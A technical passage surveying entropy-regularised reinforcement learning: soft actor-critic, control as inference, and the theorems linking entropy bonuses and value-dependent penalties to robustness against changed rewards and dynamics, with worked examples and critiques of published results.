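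The danger of the cliff barely affects the agent's choice at the start. If a wall replaced the cliff and removed the downward move, the agent would still choose the field 68% of the time, because it is avoiding a place with few useful moves. Disturbances often do the most harm in such places. If, after training, gusts of wind blow the agent off each ledge square with probability 0.1, the ordinary agent falls 27% of the time and the agent with τ = 1 falls about 9% of the time. However, the agent with τ = 1 takes 5.4 steps on average instead of 4. If the gusts hit the field instead of the ledge, the entropy-regularised agent would do worse than the ordinary one.

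### From soft Q-learning to soft actor-critic

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) uses soft values to correct an error in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. Early estimates are noisy, and the action with the highest estimate is often one the agent has overestimated, so taking the maximum overestimates future reward. Its algorithm, G-learning, starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the estimates improve.

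Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on a cliff grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for each fall, while the agent took a random action a tenth of the time. Q-learning soon found the shortest path, along the edge, and kept falling off, whereas G-learning stayed further away. Fox and colleagues penalise the KL divergence from a uniform policy instead of rewarding entropy, so they attribute this caution to the large penalty for ruling out the downward move. In the grid with the ledge and the field, this version would impose a penalty of up to 0.69τ for each ledge square and none for wandering in the field, and the agent would switch to the field at τ = 0.96 instead of 0.72. G-learning lowers the temperature towards zero, so its caution protects the agent while it learns and then disappears.

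Soft Q-learning, the 2017 algorithm of Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate Q and extends the method to continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's motors. The sum over actions becomes an integral, and the agent can no longer sample directly from the softmax policy, so a second network learns to produce approximate samples. The researchers wanted the policy to learn all the ways of doing a task. They suggested that such a policy would be a good starting point for learning more specific skills, and that knowing several ways would help an agent recover from adversarial disturbances.

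Soft actor-critic followed in 2018 and alternates between two steps:

1. The critic estimates Q for the current policy, including future entropy bonuses.
2. The actor changes the policy to reduce its KL divergence from the softmax of that Q.

*Soft Actor-Critic* proves that, for a finite set of actions, each round leaves the soft value at least as high as before and the process converges to the best policy in the designer's chosen family. The practical algorithm uses neural networks, takes a small step on each part in turn and reuses stored experience, so it needs less data. Its policy is usually Gaussian, with a single peak, so it cannot give high probability to two well-separated actions in the same state and low probability to those in between, even if both lead to good routes. It can still prefer wide passages, because that preference comes through Q.

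The temperature was hard to set because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing τ by it. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated walking robot needed a reward scale about a hundred times larger than the usual test problems did. They therefore fixed a target for the average entropy and let the algorithm raise τ when the policy became too predictable and lower it when the policy became too random. Entropy could still differ from state to state. With this method, training determines τ, so the designer no longer sets it directly as a level of caution.

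### Actions the agent chooses and outcomes it does not

Log-sum-exp is easy to confuse with entropic risk because their formulas are similar. A choice between a safe 4 and the gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise shows the difference.

| Calculation | What it combines | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), τ = 1 | two actions, worth 7 and 4 | 7.05 | best action: 7 |
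| −(1/β) log E[exp(−βx)], β = 0.1 | two outcomes, 10 and −20 | −0.68 | mean: 7 |
| τ log E[exp(x/τ)], τ = 1 | two outcomes, 10 and −20 | 9.89 | mean: 7 |

The soft value combines the values of the actions the agent can choose, and is never below the value of the best action. Adding another action always raises it. Entropic risk is computed over outcomes, which the agent does not choose. Its negative sign gives more weight to bad outcomes, so it is never above the mean. An entropy-regularised agent uses the ordinary mean over outcomes.

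Jacobson's one-step control problem shows that entropic risk and entropy regularisation can have very different effects. With x = 3 and σ² = 1, entropic risk at β = 0.25 moves the control from −1.5 to −2. Entropy regularisation makes the control Gaussian with variance τ/4, but its mean stays at −1.5 for every τ. Levine notes that the mean of the maximum-entropy policy equals the ordinary optimal control in every system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Removing the randomness from such a controller after training therefore leaves the risk-neutral controller.

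### Control as inference

The last row of the table comes from treating control as a problem in probability. Levine shifts the rewards so that none is positive, then gives each step a yes-or-no variable that marks it as "optimal" with probability exp(r/τ). He then infers which actions the agent would have taken, given that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a run under this condition is proportional to its original probability times exp(return/τ).

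Working backwards from the last step gives log-sum-exp over actions, as before (up to a constant). But the next state is also part of the run, and inference treats it in the same way:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)].

This is entropic risk with β = −1/τ, so the agent seeks risk. Conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about its luck as well as its actions, so it overestimates its chance of winning. At τ = 1, it values the gamble at 9.89. If the chance of winning were 1%, the gamble's mean would be −19.7, but the agent would still value it at 5.39 and prefer it to the safe 4.

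Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it can influence the dynamics and is penalised for departing from the true ones. In the dual representation, the agent maximises the mean under q minus τ KL(q, p), so q is chosen in the agent's favour rather than by an adversary, as in the risk-averse case. Todorov's controller uses the same exponential average without being over-optimistic, because it can actually choose the transition probabilities.

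To remove the optimism, Levine fixes the dynamics. Instead of computing the exact conditional distribution over runs, the agent looks for the closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, in which the start and the transitions keep their true probabilities and only the policy may vary. The transition probabilities then appear on both sides of the ratio inside the logarithm and cancel. Up to a constant and a factor of τ, what remains is

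−E[return + τ × entropy of the policy at each step].

Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the return plus the entropy bonus. This method takes an ordinary expectation over next states, as in the soft Bellman equation, so the two gambles are again worth 7 and −19.7. If the dynamics are deterministic, there are no chance outcomes to be optimistic about, and both methods give the same policy.

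The fix works, but it weakens the argument that inference justifies the objective. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that the full likelihood rewards variance, and that having to optimise a restricted lower bound suggests the likelihood was not the right goal. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a modified framework for an agent that does not know the system it controls.

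### Pushes, slopes and obstacles

The best-known early evidence for robustness came from the walking study by Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues. They trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, only on flat ground and without a simulator. It learned to walk in about 400 attempts, or two hours. When they pushed it backwards for about a second or sideways for about half a second, it recovered in all ten repetitions. It also walked up and down a slope, rammed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs, again in all ten repetitions.

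The tests on the real robot had no comparison policy. In simulation, the soft actor-critic policy withstood half-second sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, compared with 130 for the best policy from 1,000 training runs of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another widely used algorithm. Training had not included pushes, either in simulation or on the real robot.

This large difference may not be due to the entropy bonus, because the two algorithms also differ in how they estimate values and reuse data, and the study did not report the same push test for soft actor-critic without the bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues "suspect" that entropy maximisation caused the result in simulation, but they state it as fact when they discuss the real robot. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a longer report on the same algorithm, also states it as fact.

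*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) describes the earlier claims of robustness as conjecture. It illustrates the effect with a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. Eysenbach and Levine trained the robot with no obstacles and then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary policy always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the entropy-regularised policy used many routes, some of which went round it. Proofs about robustness to changed rewards appeared from 2019, and in later experiments the entropy bonus did not help on some precise control tasks.

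That benefit requires the agent to keep acting randomly after training. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many researchers train a random policy but evaluate a deterministic version of it. In the grid with the ledge and the field, an agent that always takes its most likely action uses the ledge at τ = 0.5, as an ordinary agent does, and the field at τ = 1. It still prefers wide passages if τ is high enough, but it no longer varies its route.

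Massiani and colleagues tested deterministic policies of this kind. They trained agents at several temperatures without outside disturbances, then added random noise to the actions and counted how often each agent avoided failure in 100 episodes. One task was to lean a pendulum as far as possible towards 40° without letting it fall past 90°, using a motor too weak to hold it at 40°. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright, which earned less reward, but they withstood considerably more noise. A one-legged hopping robot trained at higher temperatures was also harder to knock over, but its gait was slower, and in some cases it only stood still.

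## 2019 to 2022: proofs that entropy regularisation protects against changed rewards

The proofs that an entropy bonus protects against changed rewards start from an older result about prediction. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe a game in which a forecaster gives every possible outcome a probability before one of them occurs. If the outcome is x, the forecaster loses −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the forecast gave it. An opponent called Nature picks the true distribution p from a set that both players know. The forecaster's expected loss is

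E_p[−log q(x)] = entropy of p + KL(p, q).

If Nature picks the distribution with the highest entropy in the set, the forecaster loses at least that entropy. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under broad conditions, the forecaster can guarantee losing no more than that by announcing the same distribution.

Suppose a machine has 0, 1 or 2 faults a day, and the forecaster knows only that the average is 0.5. The highest-entropy distribution with this average has probabilities of about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. Under logarithmic loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability given to the actual outcome, the losses are 0.48, 1.32 and 2.15. They rise in equal steps, so the expected loss depends only on the average number of faults and is 0.90 under every distribution with that average. Topsøe described the result for this loss in 1979, and Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other loss functions.

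### An adversary who predicts the agent's actions

In reinforcement learning, the agent takes Nature's side of the game. It chooses a distribution π over actions, and an adversary tries to predict which action it will take. Over all predictions q, the smallest value of E_π[−log q(a)] is the entropy of π, which the adversary achieves by setting q = π. In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine added the expected reward to both sides of this identity. With a temperature τ, the result is

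E_π[r(a)] + τ × entropy of π = min over q of E_π[r(a) − τ log q(a)].

The left side is the entropy-regularised objective in one state. The right side is what the agent would earn if the adversary replaced each reward r(a) with r(a) − τ log q(a). The identity extends to whole runs because changing the rewards does not change which states a given policy visits. The adversary can therefore choose a prediction for each state separately, and the results for the states visited sum to the result for the run.

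Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two actions. The first action has a reward of 2 and the second has a reward of 1. At τ = 1, the softmax policy takes the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The adversary adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the first reward and −log 0.27 = 1.31 to the second, so both become 2.31, which is also the soft value.

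This is a strange worst case, because both rewards are higher than the true ones. A probability is never above 1, so −log q(a) is never negative, and the adversary can only raise rewards. It must raise at least one, because the two probabilities in its prediction sum to 1 and so cannot both be 1. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the rewards in this set are "easier" than the original. The true rewards of 2 and 1 are not in the set, and a guarantee of 2.31 does not protect an agent that may earn less than its designer expected.

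### Entropy measured against a reference policy

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove this oddity by penalising the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ instead of rewarding entropy. If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the divergence is log n minus the entropy, so the two objectives differ by τ log n at every step. They lead to the same policy if every state has the same number of actions and the policy cannot affect the length of a run. (Neither condition holds in the grid with the ledge and the field, so the policies differ there.)

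Write Δ(a) for the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, with a negative Δ(a) for an increase. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the KL penalty corresponds to the limit

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

in each state. To see why, set q(a) = π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ). The limit then requires the q(a) to sum to at most 1, and the agent's expected loss of reward is

E_π[Δ(a)] = τ KL(π, π₀) − τ KL(π, q).

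The second divergence is never negative, so the loss is at most τ KL(π, π₀). The adversary achieves this maximum with q = π, which means Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)). This choice lowers the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does and raises the rewards of actions that it takes less often.

In the bandit, this adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, so both are about 1.62. The agent then gains nothing by switching policies, and the adversary cannot do more harm, so the two are in equilibrium. Ortega and Lee had pointed out the agent's indifference for single decisions in 2014.

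The table compares four policies for the bandit at τ = 1.

| Policy | Expected true reward | Worst case, KL penalty | "Worst case", entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the first action | 2 | 1.31 | 2 |
| first action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2.31 |
| each action half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.19 |
| always the second action | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |

The last two columns differ by log 2, or 0.69, in every row, so they rank the policies the same way. Only the KL column can be read as a worst-case reward. The softmax policy's expected reward is 0.27 lower than that of always choosing the first action, but its worst case is 0.31 higher.

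The same policy is also safe against milder changes. If the rewards change to 1.5 and 2.05, just inside the limit, the softmax policy earns about 1.65, while always choosing the first action earns 1.5.

This adversary cannot lower every reward in a state at once. It can lower a single action's reward by at most τ log n, and it approaches that limit only by raising the other rewards without bound. In a state with one available action, it cannot lower the reward at all. If a state turns out to be bad whatever the agent does there, the adversary can represent this by lowering the reward of the action that leads there, again by at most τ log n.

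When a task has several steps, the adversary subtracts each action's advantage from its reward. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus the soft value of the state, so every action is then worth the same. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the cell next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

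They also study a wider family of divergences, some of which allow the best policy to give an action zero probability. In that case, the indifference holds only among the actions the agent takes.

### Why a higher temperature seemed to reduce robustness

Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that raising the temperature shrank the set of rewards against which the agent was robust. This happens because they used entropy without a reference policy. An adversary that raises both of the bandit's rewards equally has to raise them by at least τ log 2, so a higher temperature excludes more of the rewards near the true ones.

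With the KL penalty, the set grows with the temperature instead, and every set contains those for lower temperatures.

| τ | Chance of the first action | Largest cut to one reward, KL penalty | Guaranteed reward, KL penalty | Soft value, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.35 | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.69 | 1.62 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.39 | 1.56 | 2.95 |

The guaranteed reward falls as τ rises because it has to hold for more possible rewards.

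### A set that depends on the policy

In an ordinary robust problem, the designer fixes the uncertainty set before the agent chooses a policy. The limit used by Brekelmans and colleagues also gives a fixed set if it applies in each state separately. In their second paper, Eysenbach and Levine limit only an average over the states that the policy visits, so the uncertainty set changes with the policy.

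Suppose a policy visits state A in 90% of its runs and state B in the other 10%. The adversary may lower every reward in A by 0.1 if it raises every reward in B by 0.9, since the two changes cancel on average. The same change breaks the limit for a policy that always visits A, so a designer cannot list the protected rewards without knowing which policy the agent will learn. The averaging does not make the worst case any worse for a given policy, because the expected gain in B offsets the expected loss in A.

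The second paper also introduces a budget ε. At τ = 1, the set for a single decision contains the changes for which

log Σ exp(Δ(a)) ≤ ε.

The worst-case reward equals the entropy-regularised objective only at ε = 0, not at some positive ε as the theorem states. With a positive budget ε, the adversary can also lower every reward by ε, so the guarantee drops by ε. In the bandit, ε = 0 gives a guarantee of 2.31, while ε = log 2 gives 1.62 and exactly the set that Brekelmans and colleagues use. The error is harmless here because subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best, but it matters more in the theorem about changed dynamics.

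### Any concave objective

Entropy is only one of many bonuses with an adversary behind them. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, consider any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A concave function never lies above its tangent planes, so its value at any point is the lowest value that those planes take there. Each plane is a weighted sum of the visit frequencies plus a constant. The weights work exactly like rewards, so choosing a plane amounts to choosing a reward function r′ and adding a penalty that depends on it. This gives

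max over policies of the objective = min over r′ of { best return under r′ + penalty(r′) }.

On the left, the agent maximises over policies and the adversary then picks the lowest plane. On the right, the adversary moves first. Husain and colleagues use a minimax theorem to reverse the order.

The worst-case reward is the gradient of the regularised objective at the optimal policy. For a KL penalty, this gradient is r − τ log(π/π₀), as before. Husain and colleagues use a uniform reference policy for soft actor-critic, so their adversary can lower rewards as well as raise them.

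They also prove that the policy learned with the bonus is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. They call this "striking", but the result is weak when the adversary has made the agent indifferent between actions. In the bandit, both actions are worth 1.62 under the worst-case reward, so every policy is optimal for it. The theorem that the agent maximises its guaranteed reward is more informative, because only the 73% policy does this.

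Under a technical condition, the worst-case reward has the form

r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ × expected V(s′)

for some function V of the state. Under this reward, an action that leads to better states pays less immediately, by just enough to cancel the advantage. The adversary's rewards therefore reflect the transition probabilities even if the original rewards do not.

The result also applies where nobody has specified a reward. In imitation learning, the agent tries to match the visit frequencies of an expert. The adversary then looks for rewards that are low in general but high where the expert goes. For an agent that only tries to spread its visits evenly over all states and actions, the adversary pays a penalty for making rewards low anywhere. (State entropy, which leaves out the actions, has a separate theory.)

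Husain and colleagues extend the duality to deep Q-learning, where a network learns by reducing the squared error in the Bellman equation. They link this error to a bonus based on the squares of the visit frequencies. Their equality requires a penalty that never falls as the error rises, but the squared error falls as a negative error rises towards zero. The theorem therefore gives only an inequality for the loss used in practice.

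### Tests with altered rewards

To test the idea, Husain and colleagues used an incorrect reward to train soft actor-critic to swing up a pendulum. They added a bonus of about 5 whenever the true reward was −5 or lower, which made poor positions look better than they were. On the true reward, agents trained with some entropy regularisation did better than the agent trained without it, but an entropy weight of 1 damaged performance. Results were similar for a running robot, where performance fell at a weight of 2.5.

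The pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on its angle and speed, so removing the bonus lowers the rewards of all actions in a state together. The adversary for a KL penalty cannot make this change, so the improvement, though real, is not an example of the guarantee.

Eysenbach and Levine compared methods on four simulated control tasks using the adversary's reward, r − log π. Methods with and without the entropy bonus could both earn a high ordinary reward, but only the agent with the bonus did well on the adversary's reward. On average, r − log π equals reward plus entropy, which this agent had trained to maximise, so the experiment confirms that training worked but adds little independent evidence of robustness.

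A designer may instead start with a list of possible rewards and want a policy that does well on the worst of them. Eysenbach and Levine show that entropy regularisation can always produce this policy with a suitable reward function, but the one they construct is log π*, where π* is the policy the designer is trying to find. They therefore propose an approximation that searches for a reward for which entropy regularisation protects against every reward on the list. On ten bandit problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, it achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for choosing the action with the highest minimum reward.

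### Guessing an unknown goal

Their 2019 paper also connects entropy regularisation to uncertainty about rewards without an adversary. In its setting, an agent must find the one action that solves a task. The agent knows the probability p(a) that each action a is the right one, and it draws actions from a fixed policy π until it succeeds. The expected number of attempts is Σ p(a)/π(a). The policy that minimises this number makes π(a) proportional to the square root of p(a), which is the softmax policy for the reward ½ log p(a) at τ = 1.

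If two actions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 of being correct, an agent that cannot learn from failure does best by randomising. It chooses the likelier action two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. Choosing evenly takes 2 attempts, and always choosing the likelier action may never succeed. An agent with memory would need only 1.2, because it would try the likelier action first and then the other. Eysenbach and Levine compare the problem to a doctor who tries treatments until the patient recovers, but a doctor would remember which treatments had failed.

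### The theorem about changed dynamics

Changed transition probabilities are harder to handle than changed rewards because they alter which states the agent reaches. The main theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's second paper addresses this case. It assumes runs of T steps, positive rewards, transition probabilities P with finite entropy, and τ = 1. To protect the return from r, the agent trains on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

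r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + entropy of the next state after (s, a).

Write J(π; P, r) for the expected total reward plus the expected total of the policy's entropies. The theorem states that, for some constant ε greater than the best policy's entropy,

min over P̃ of J(π; P̃, r) ≥ T × exp(J(π; P, r̄)).

The adversary may choose any transition probabilities P̃ that satisfy

E[ Σ over steps of log Σ P(s, a′, s′)/P̃(s, a′, s′) ] ≤ ε.

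The inner sum covers every action a′ and every next state s′, and becomes an integral if these are continuous. The expectation uses the policy π and the original P.

This is a lower bound and not an equivalence, so the agent maximises a quantity that may lie well below its true worst case. The first half of the proof takes the logarithm of the return and reweights runs from P̃ to P. Jensen's inequality, which bounds the logarithm of an average from below by the average of the logarithms, then gives

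log(expected return under P̃) ≥ log T + E[(1/T) Σ log r] − KL(runs under P, runs under P̃).

The second half uses the limit on P̃ to bound the KL term. The identity from the forecasting game turns that bound into the entropy of the actions and next states.

The theorem as printed fails in a one-step example whenever the adversary's set is non-empty. The reward is always 1, and there are two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states. The left side is 1 + log 2 = 1.69 whatever the adversary does, but the right side is exp(log 2 + log 2) = 4. The proof replaces the limit ε with a penalty and omits the penalty's value. Restoring it multiplies the right side by exp(−ε). The set is non-empty only if ε is at least log 4, so the corrected right side is at most 1 and the bound holds.

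The correction changes what a higher temperature can achieve. In a separate lemma, Eysenbach and Levine show that ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the run, and they conclude that a more random policy is robust to a larger set. But the guaranteed return falls by a factor of about 2.72 for each extra nat (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) of ε and rises by the same factor for each extra nat of policy entropy, so equal increases in the two cancel.

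### How far the bound reaches

The pessimistic reward gives entropy far more weight than most users would. If the dynamics' entropy is the same everywhere, training on (1/T) log r at τ = 1 is equivalent to training on log r at τ = T. For example, if an agent chooses between rewards of 7 and 4 in each of ten rounds, and its choices have no other effect, the policy that maximises the bound chooses the reward of 7 only 51% of the time.

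Conversely, training an agent on an ordinary reward gives a guarantee for a different reward. In a run of 100 steps, adding 0.1 to the training reward corresponds to multiplying the protected reward by exp(10), or about 22,000. Eysenbach and Levine also list as a limitation that computing the pessimistic reward requires a good model of the dynamics if the dynamics' entropy varies between states.

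The entropy bonus appears because Eysenbach and Levine measure the adversary's changes by summing P/P̃ over all actions and next states, including actions that the agent rarely takes. The resulting set is not the usual KL ball, which contains the models within a given KL divergence of the nominal one. If it were a ball defined by the KL term in the first half of the proof, that term would be bounded by a constant, and the agent would only have to maximise the average log reward, with no entropy bonus.

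Unlike the adversaries behind CVaR and entropic risk, this one can add outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model. But it cannot remove an existing outcome, because dividing by a zero probability makes the sum infinite.

Eysenbach and Levine work out the set for a system whose state and action are numbers between −10 and 10. The next state is Gaussian with variance 1, and the adversary doubles the variance and shifts the mean by b. They find that this is allowed if

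b²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20 ≤ ε/T.

The two constants add up to about 5.65 nats per step, which the policy's entropy would have to cover before the adversary can shift the mean at all. That is the entropy of an even choice among 284 actions. On an interval of length 20, no policy has an entropy above log 20, about 3.0 nats. The constant 8√π should be √(8π), which reduces the total to 4.61 nats, still above that limit. The lemma's exact expression for ε also includes a term for the randomness of the changed dynamics, which may make up the difference, but the designer does not control that term through the temperature.

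By the same measure, leaving the dynamics unchanged uses log(20 × 20) = 5.99 nats, and doubling the variance uses less. A budget of 5 nats would therefore admit the noisier system but exclude the original. If the states were unbounded, shifting the mean without adding noise would require an infinite budget, so the set would exclude a steady push of the kind Jacobson's adversary applies.

Eysenbach and Levine say they do not know how their set relates to KL balls or to the disturbances in H-infinity control, and that entropy regularisation may not protect against either. Other researchers obtained exact equivalences for changed dynamics with regularisers that depend on the value function. A later impossibility theorem limits the protection that policy entropy can provide.

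### Changed masses, obstacles and pushes

The experiments in the second paper are more encouraging than the bound. In one set, Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots after training. They compared soft actor-critic with two methods from 2019 that train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions or the dynamics. With a large temperature, soft actor-critic did at least as well as both, without needing an adversary. The adversarial methods came from a study that used an older learning algorithm, which could explain part of the difference. Eysenbach and Levine also tested modified versions of these methods to examine that possibility.

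The test with the puck and the barrier, in which varied routes helped the entropy-regularised robot, is better controlled because both agents used the same code, one with a temperature of 0.01 and the other with a temperature of almost zero. The theorem does not cover this change, because the barrier makes some of the original movements impossible.

A navigation task showed that the benefit does not come from randomness alone. The agent had to pass close to regions with a large penalty and then cross open space, where the researchers later placed an L-shaped obstacle. The entropy-regularised agent acted almost predictably near the penalty regions and more randomly afterwards, so it often got round the obstacle, while an ordinary agent always hit it. Adding the same amount of random noise to all the ordinary agent's actions helped it past the obstacle but also made it stray into the penalty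 regions.

In another test, the researchers moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents trained at every temperature did well when the puck was not moved, but only the agent with the highest temperature coped with larger displacements. Eysenbach and Levine emphasise that robustness appeared only at relatively large temperatures, though what counts as large depends on the task and the scale of the rewards. A temperature of 0.01 was enough for the puck and the barrier, but they used 10 for a task in which a robot had to press a button that appeared to have moved.

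The strictest test used a robot inserting a peg into a hole. For each trained policy, a search algorithm looked for the shift in the hole's position that did the most harm. With small shifts, both the ordinary and the entropy-regularised agent succeeded almost every time. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularised agent still solved the task, and with larger shifts both failed. The agents had trained on the usual reward, not its logarithm, so the result supports entropy regularisation as people normally use it but does not test the procedure the theorem prescribes.

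## 2021 to 2024: exact equivalences for changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem gave only a lower bound on what an entropy-regularised agent earns when the transition probabilities change. In a 2021 conference paper, Derman, Geist and Mannor obtained an equality by working in the other direction, from an uncertainty set to the penalty it requires. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from planning to learning. It shows that a penalty on the policy alone covers only changed rewards, and that changed transitions require a second regularisation term that depends on the value function.

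### Deriving the penalty

In each state, the adversary may add Δ(a) to the reward of action a and E(a, s′) to the probability that a leads to s′. It must keep ‖Δ‖ within a reward radius ε_r and ‖E‖ within a transition radius ε_P, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each state has its own limits, which its actions share, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and the robust Bellman equation applies.

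The adversary's change to the rewards costs the agent most when Δ points directly away from the list of action probabilities π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected reward then falls by ε_r‖π‖. The change to the transitions alters the agent's value by

γ Σ π(a) E(a, s′) v(s′),

summed over actions and next states. This has the same form, with the products π(a)v(s′) in place of π(a). The norm of the whole table of products is ‖π‖ × ‖v‖, so the largest loss is γε_P‖π‖‖v‖. Subtracting both losses gives

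v(s) = max over π of { Σ π(a)Q(s, a) − ‖π‖ × (ε_r + γε_P‖v‖) },

where Q(s, a) is the ordinary value of action a under the nominal model. For other norms the same argument works with the dual norm in the penalty, and for other convex sets Derman and colleagues give a general formula.

Suppose an MDP has two states, with current value estimates of 10 and 0. In the state the agent is updating, neither action earns an immediate reward. The left action leads to the state valued at 10 with probability 0.8, and the right action does so with probability 0.7. With γ = 0.9, their ordinary values are 7.2 and 6.3. If ε_r = 1 and ε_P = 0.05, the penalty is ‖π‖ × (1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10), or 1.45‖π‖.

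| Chance of going left | Nominal value | Penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.20 | 1.45 | 5.75 |
| 74% | 6.97 | 1.14 | 5.83 |
| 50% | 6.75 | 1.03 | 5.72 |

Going left 74% of the time is best. If the agent always chose the same action, the adversary could apply all of its allowed change to that action. A random agent forces it to divide the change between actions, which does less damage under a Euclidean limit.

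The penalty depends on the value function because a shift in probability matters only through the value of the states the agent reaches. If the good state were worth 100 instead of 10, the transition part of the penalty for the same shift would rise from 0.45 to 4.5. An entropy bonus with a fixed temperature cannot scale in this way.

### Probabilities that no longer sum to one

The penalty, however, depends on how large the values are, as measured by ‖v‖, when it should depend on how far apart they are. If both states were worth 10, changing the transitions could do no harm, yet ‖v‖ would rise from 10 to 14.1 and the penalty would rise with it. This happens because the uncertainty set doesn't require the changes E(a, s′) to sum to zero over the next states, so the adversary can remove probability from the good state without adding it to another.

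Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, added the missing condition. The norm of v is then replaced by the norm of v after subtracting its mean. This norm is zero when all states are equally good. In the example it is 7.07, so the penalty falls to 1.32‖π‖, the optimal probability of going left rises to 78%, and the worst case improves to 5.93. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the correction makes policies less conservative but requires some extra computation.

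Kumar and colleagues also found that, with a Euclidean limit, the best policy chooses each action in proportion to the amount by which its ordinary value exceeds the robust value of the state. In the example these amounts are 1.27 and 0.37, which gives the 78%. An action whose ordinary value is below the robust value gets no probability, whereas a softmax policy gives every action some.

Kumar and colleagues think it makes no sense for an adversary to let an agent in a grid jump several cells at once, so they forbid the adversary to change any probability that is zero in the nominal model. Like the adversary behind CVaR, theirs therefore cannot account for transitions that are possible in reality but have zero probability in the nominal model.

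The original version handles the problem less well. To guarantee a best policy, Derman and colleagues put two limits on the transition radius ε_P. The first is that ε_P must be below (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and 25 states, this is 0.022. If an action tried 100 times leads to a certain state half the time, the estimate of that one probability has a standard error of 0.05, so a radius that reflects the actual uncertainty may already be too large. The second limit equals the smallest transition probability in the nominal model. The paper writes it as a minimum over pairs of vectors and calls its interpretation unclear, but the vectors have no negative entries, so picking out a single entry of the transition table gives the minimum. In a grid where each move reaches only neighbouring cells, the smallest entry is zero, so the theorem permits no transition uncertainty.

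### Running times

Derman and colleagues measured the difference between standard robust planning, which solves a minimisation problem at every update, and the twice regularised method, which only computes a norm.

| Task | Ordinary | Twice regularised | Standard robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a policy on a 5 × 5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy on that grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |
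| One Q-learning update | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One update of a deep network (Cartpole) | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

Both robust methods gave the same values in the evaluation, as the theorem predicts, but one took 2,740 times as long as the other. Part of that gap is due to the choice of comparison method, since Iyengar's specialised method for KL sets had taken only two to five times as long as ordinary planning. Kumar and colleagues report a similar contrast for their own sets. With 50 states and 10 actions, one of their s-rectangular methods took 1.2 times as long as ordinary value iteration, while linear programming took 4.9 million times as long.

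The tests of robustness are harder to interpret. In a grid task called Mars Rover, the twice regularised agent coped with more random movements about as well as the standard robust agent, and both did better than the ordinary one. In Mountaincar, where a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, it withstood changes in gravity better than either. But these experiments used a separate limit for each state and action, with the same radii everywhere. The norm of the policy then drops out, and the penalty becomes

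ε_r + γε_P‖v‖,

a single number for every state and action. Subtracting it from every reward cannot change which policy is best, except by altering how long the agent wants the episode to last. The radii in the deep-learning tests were also tiny, at 0.0001, so large changes in gravity or mass lay outside the uncertainty set. The improvements may be real, but the equivalence doesn't explain them.

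### One theorem for every convex risk measure

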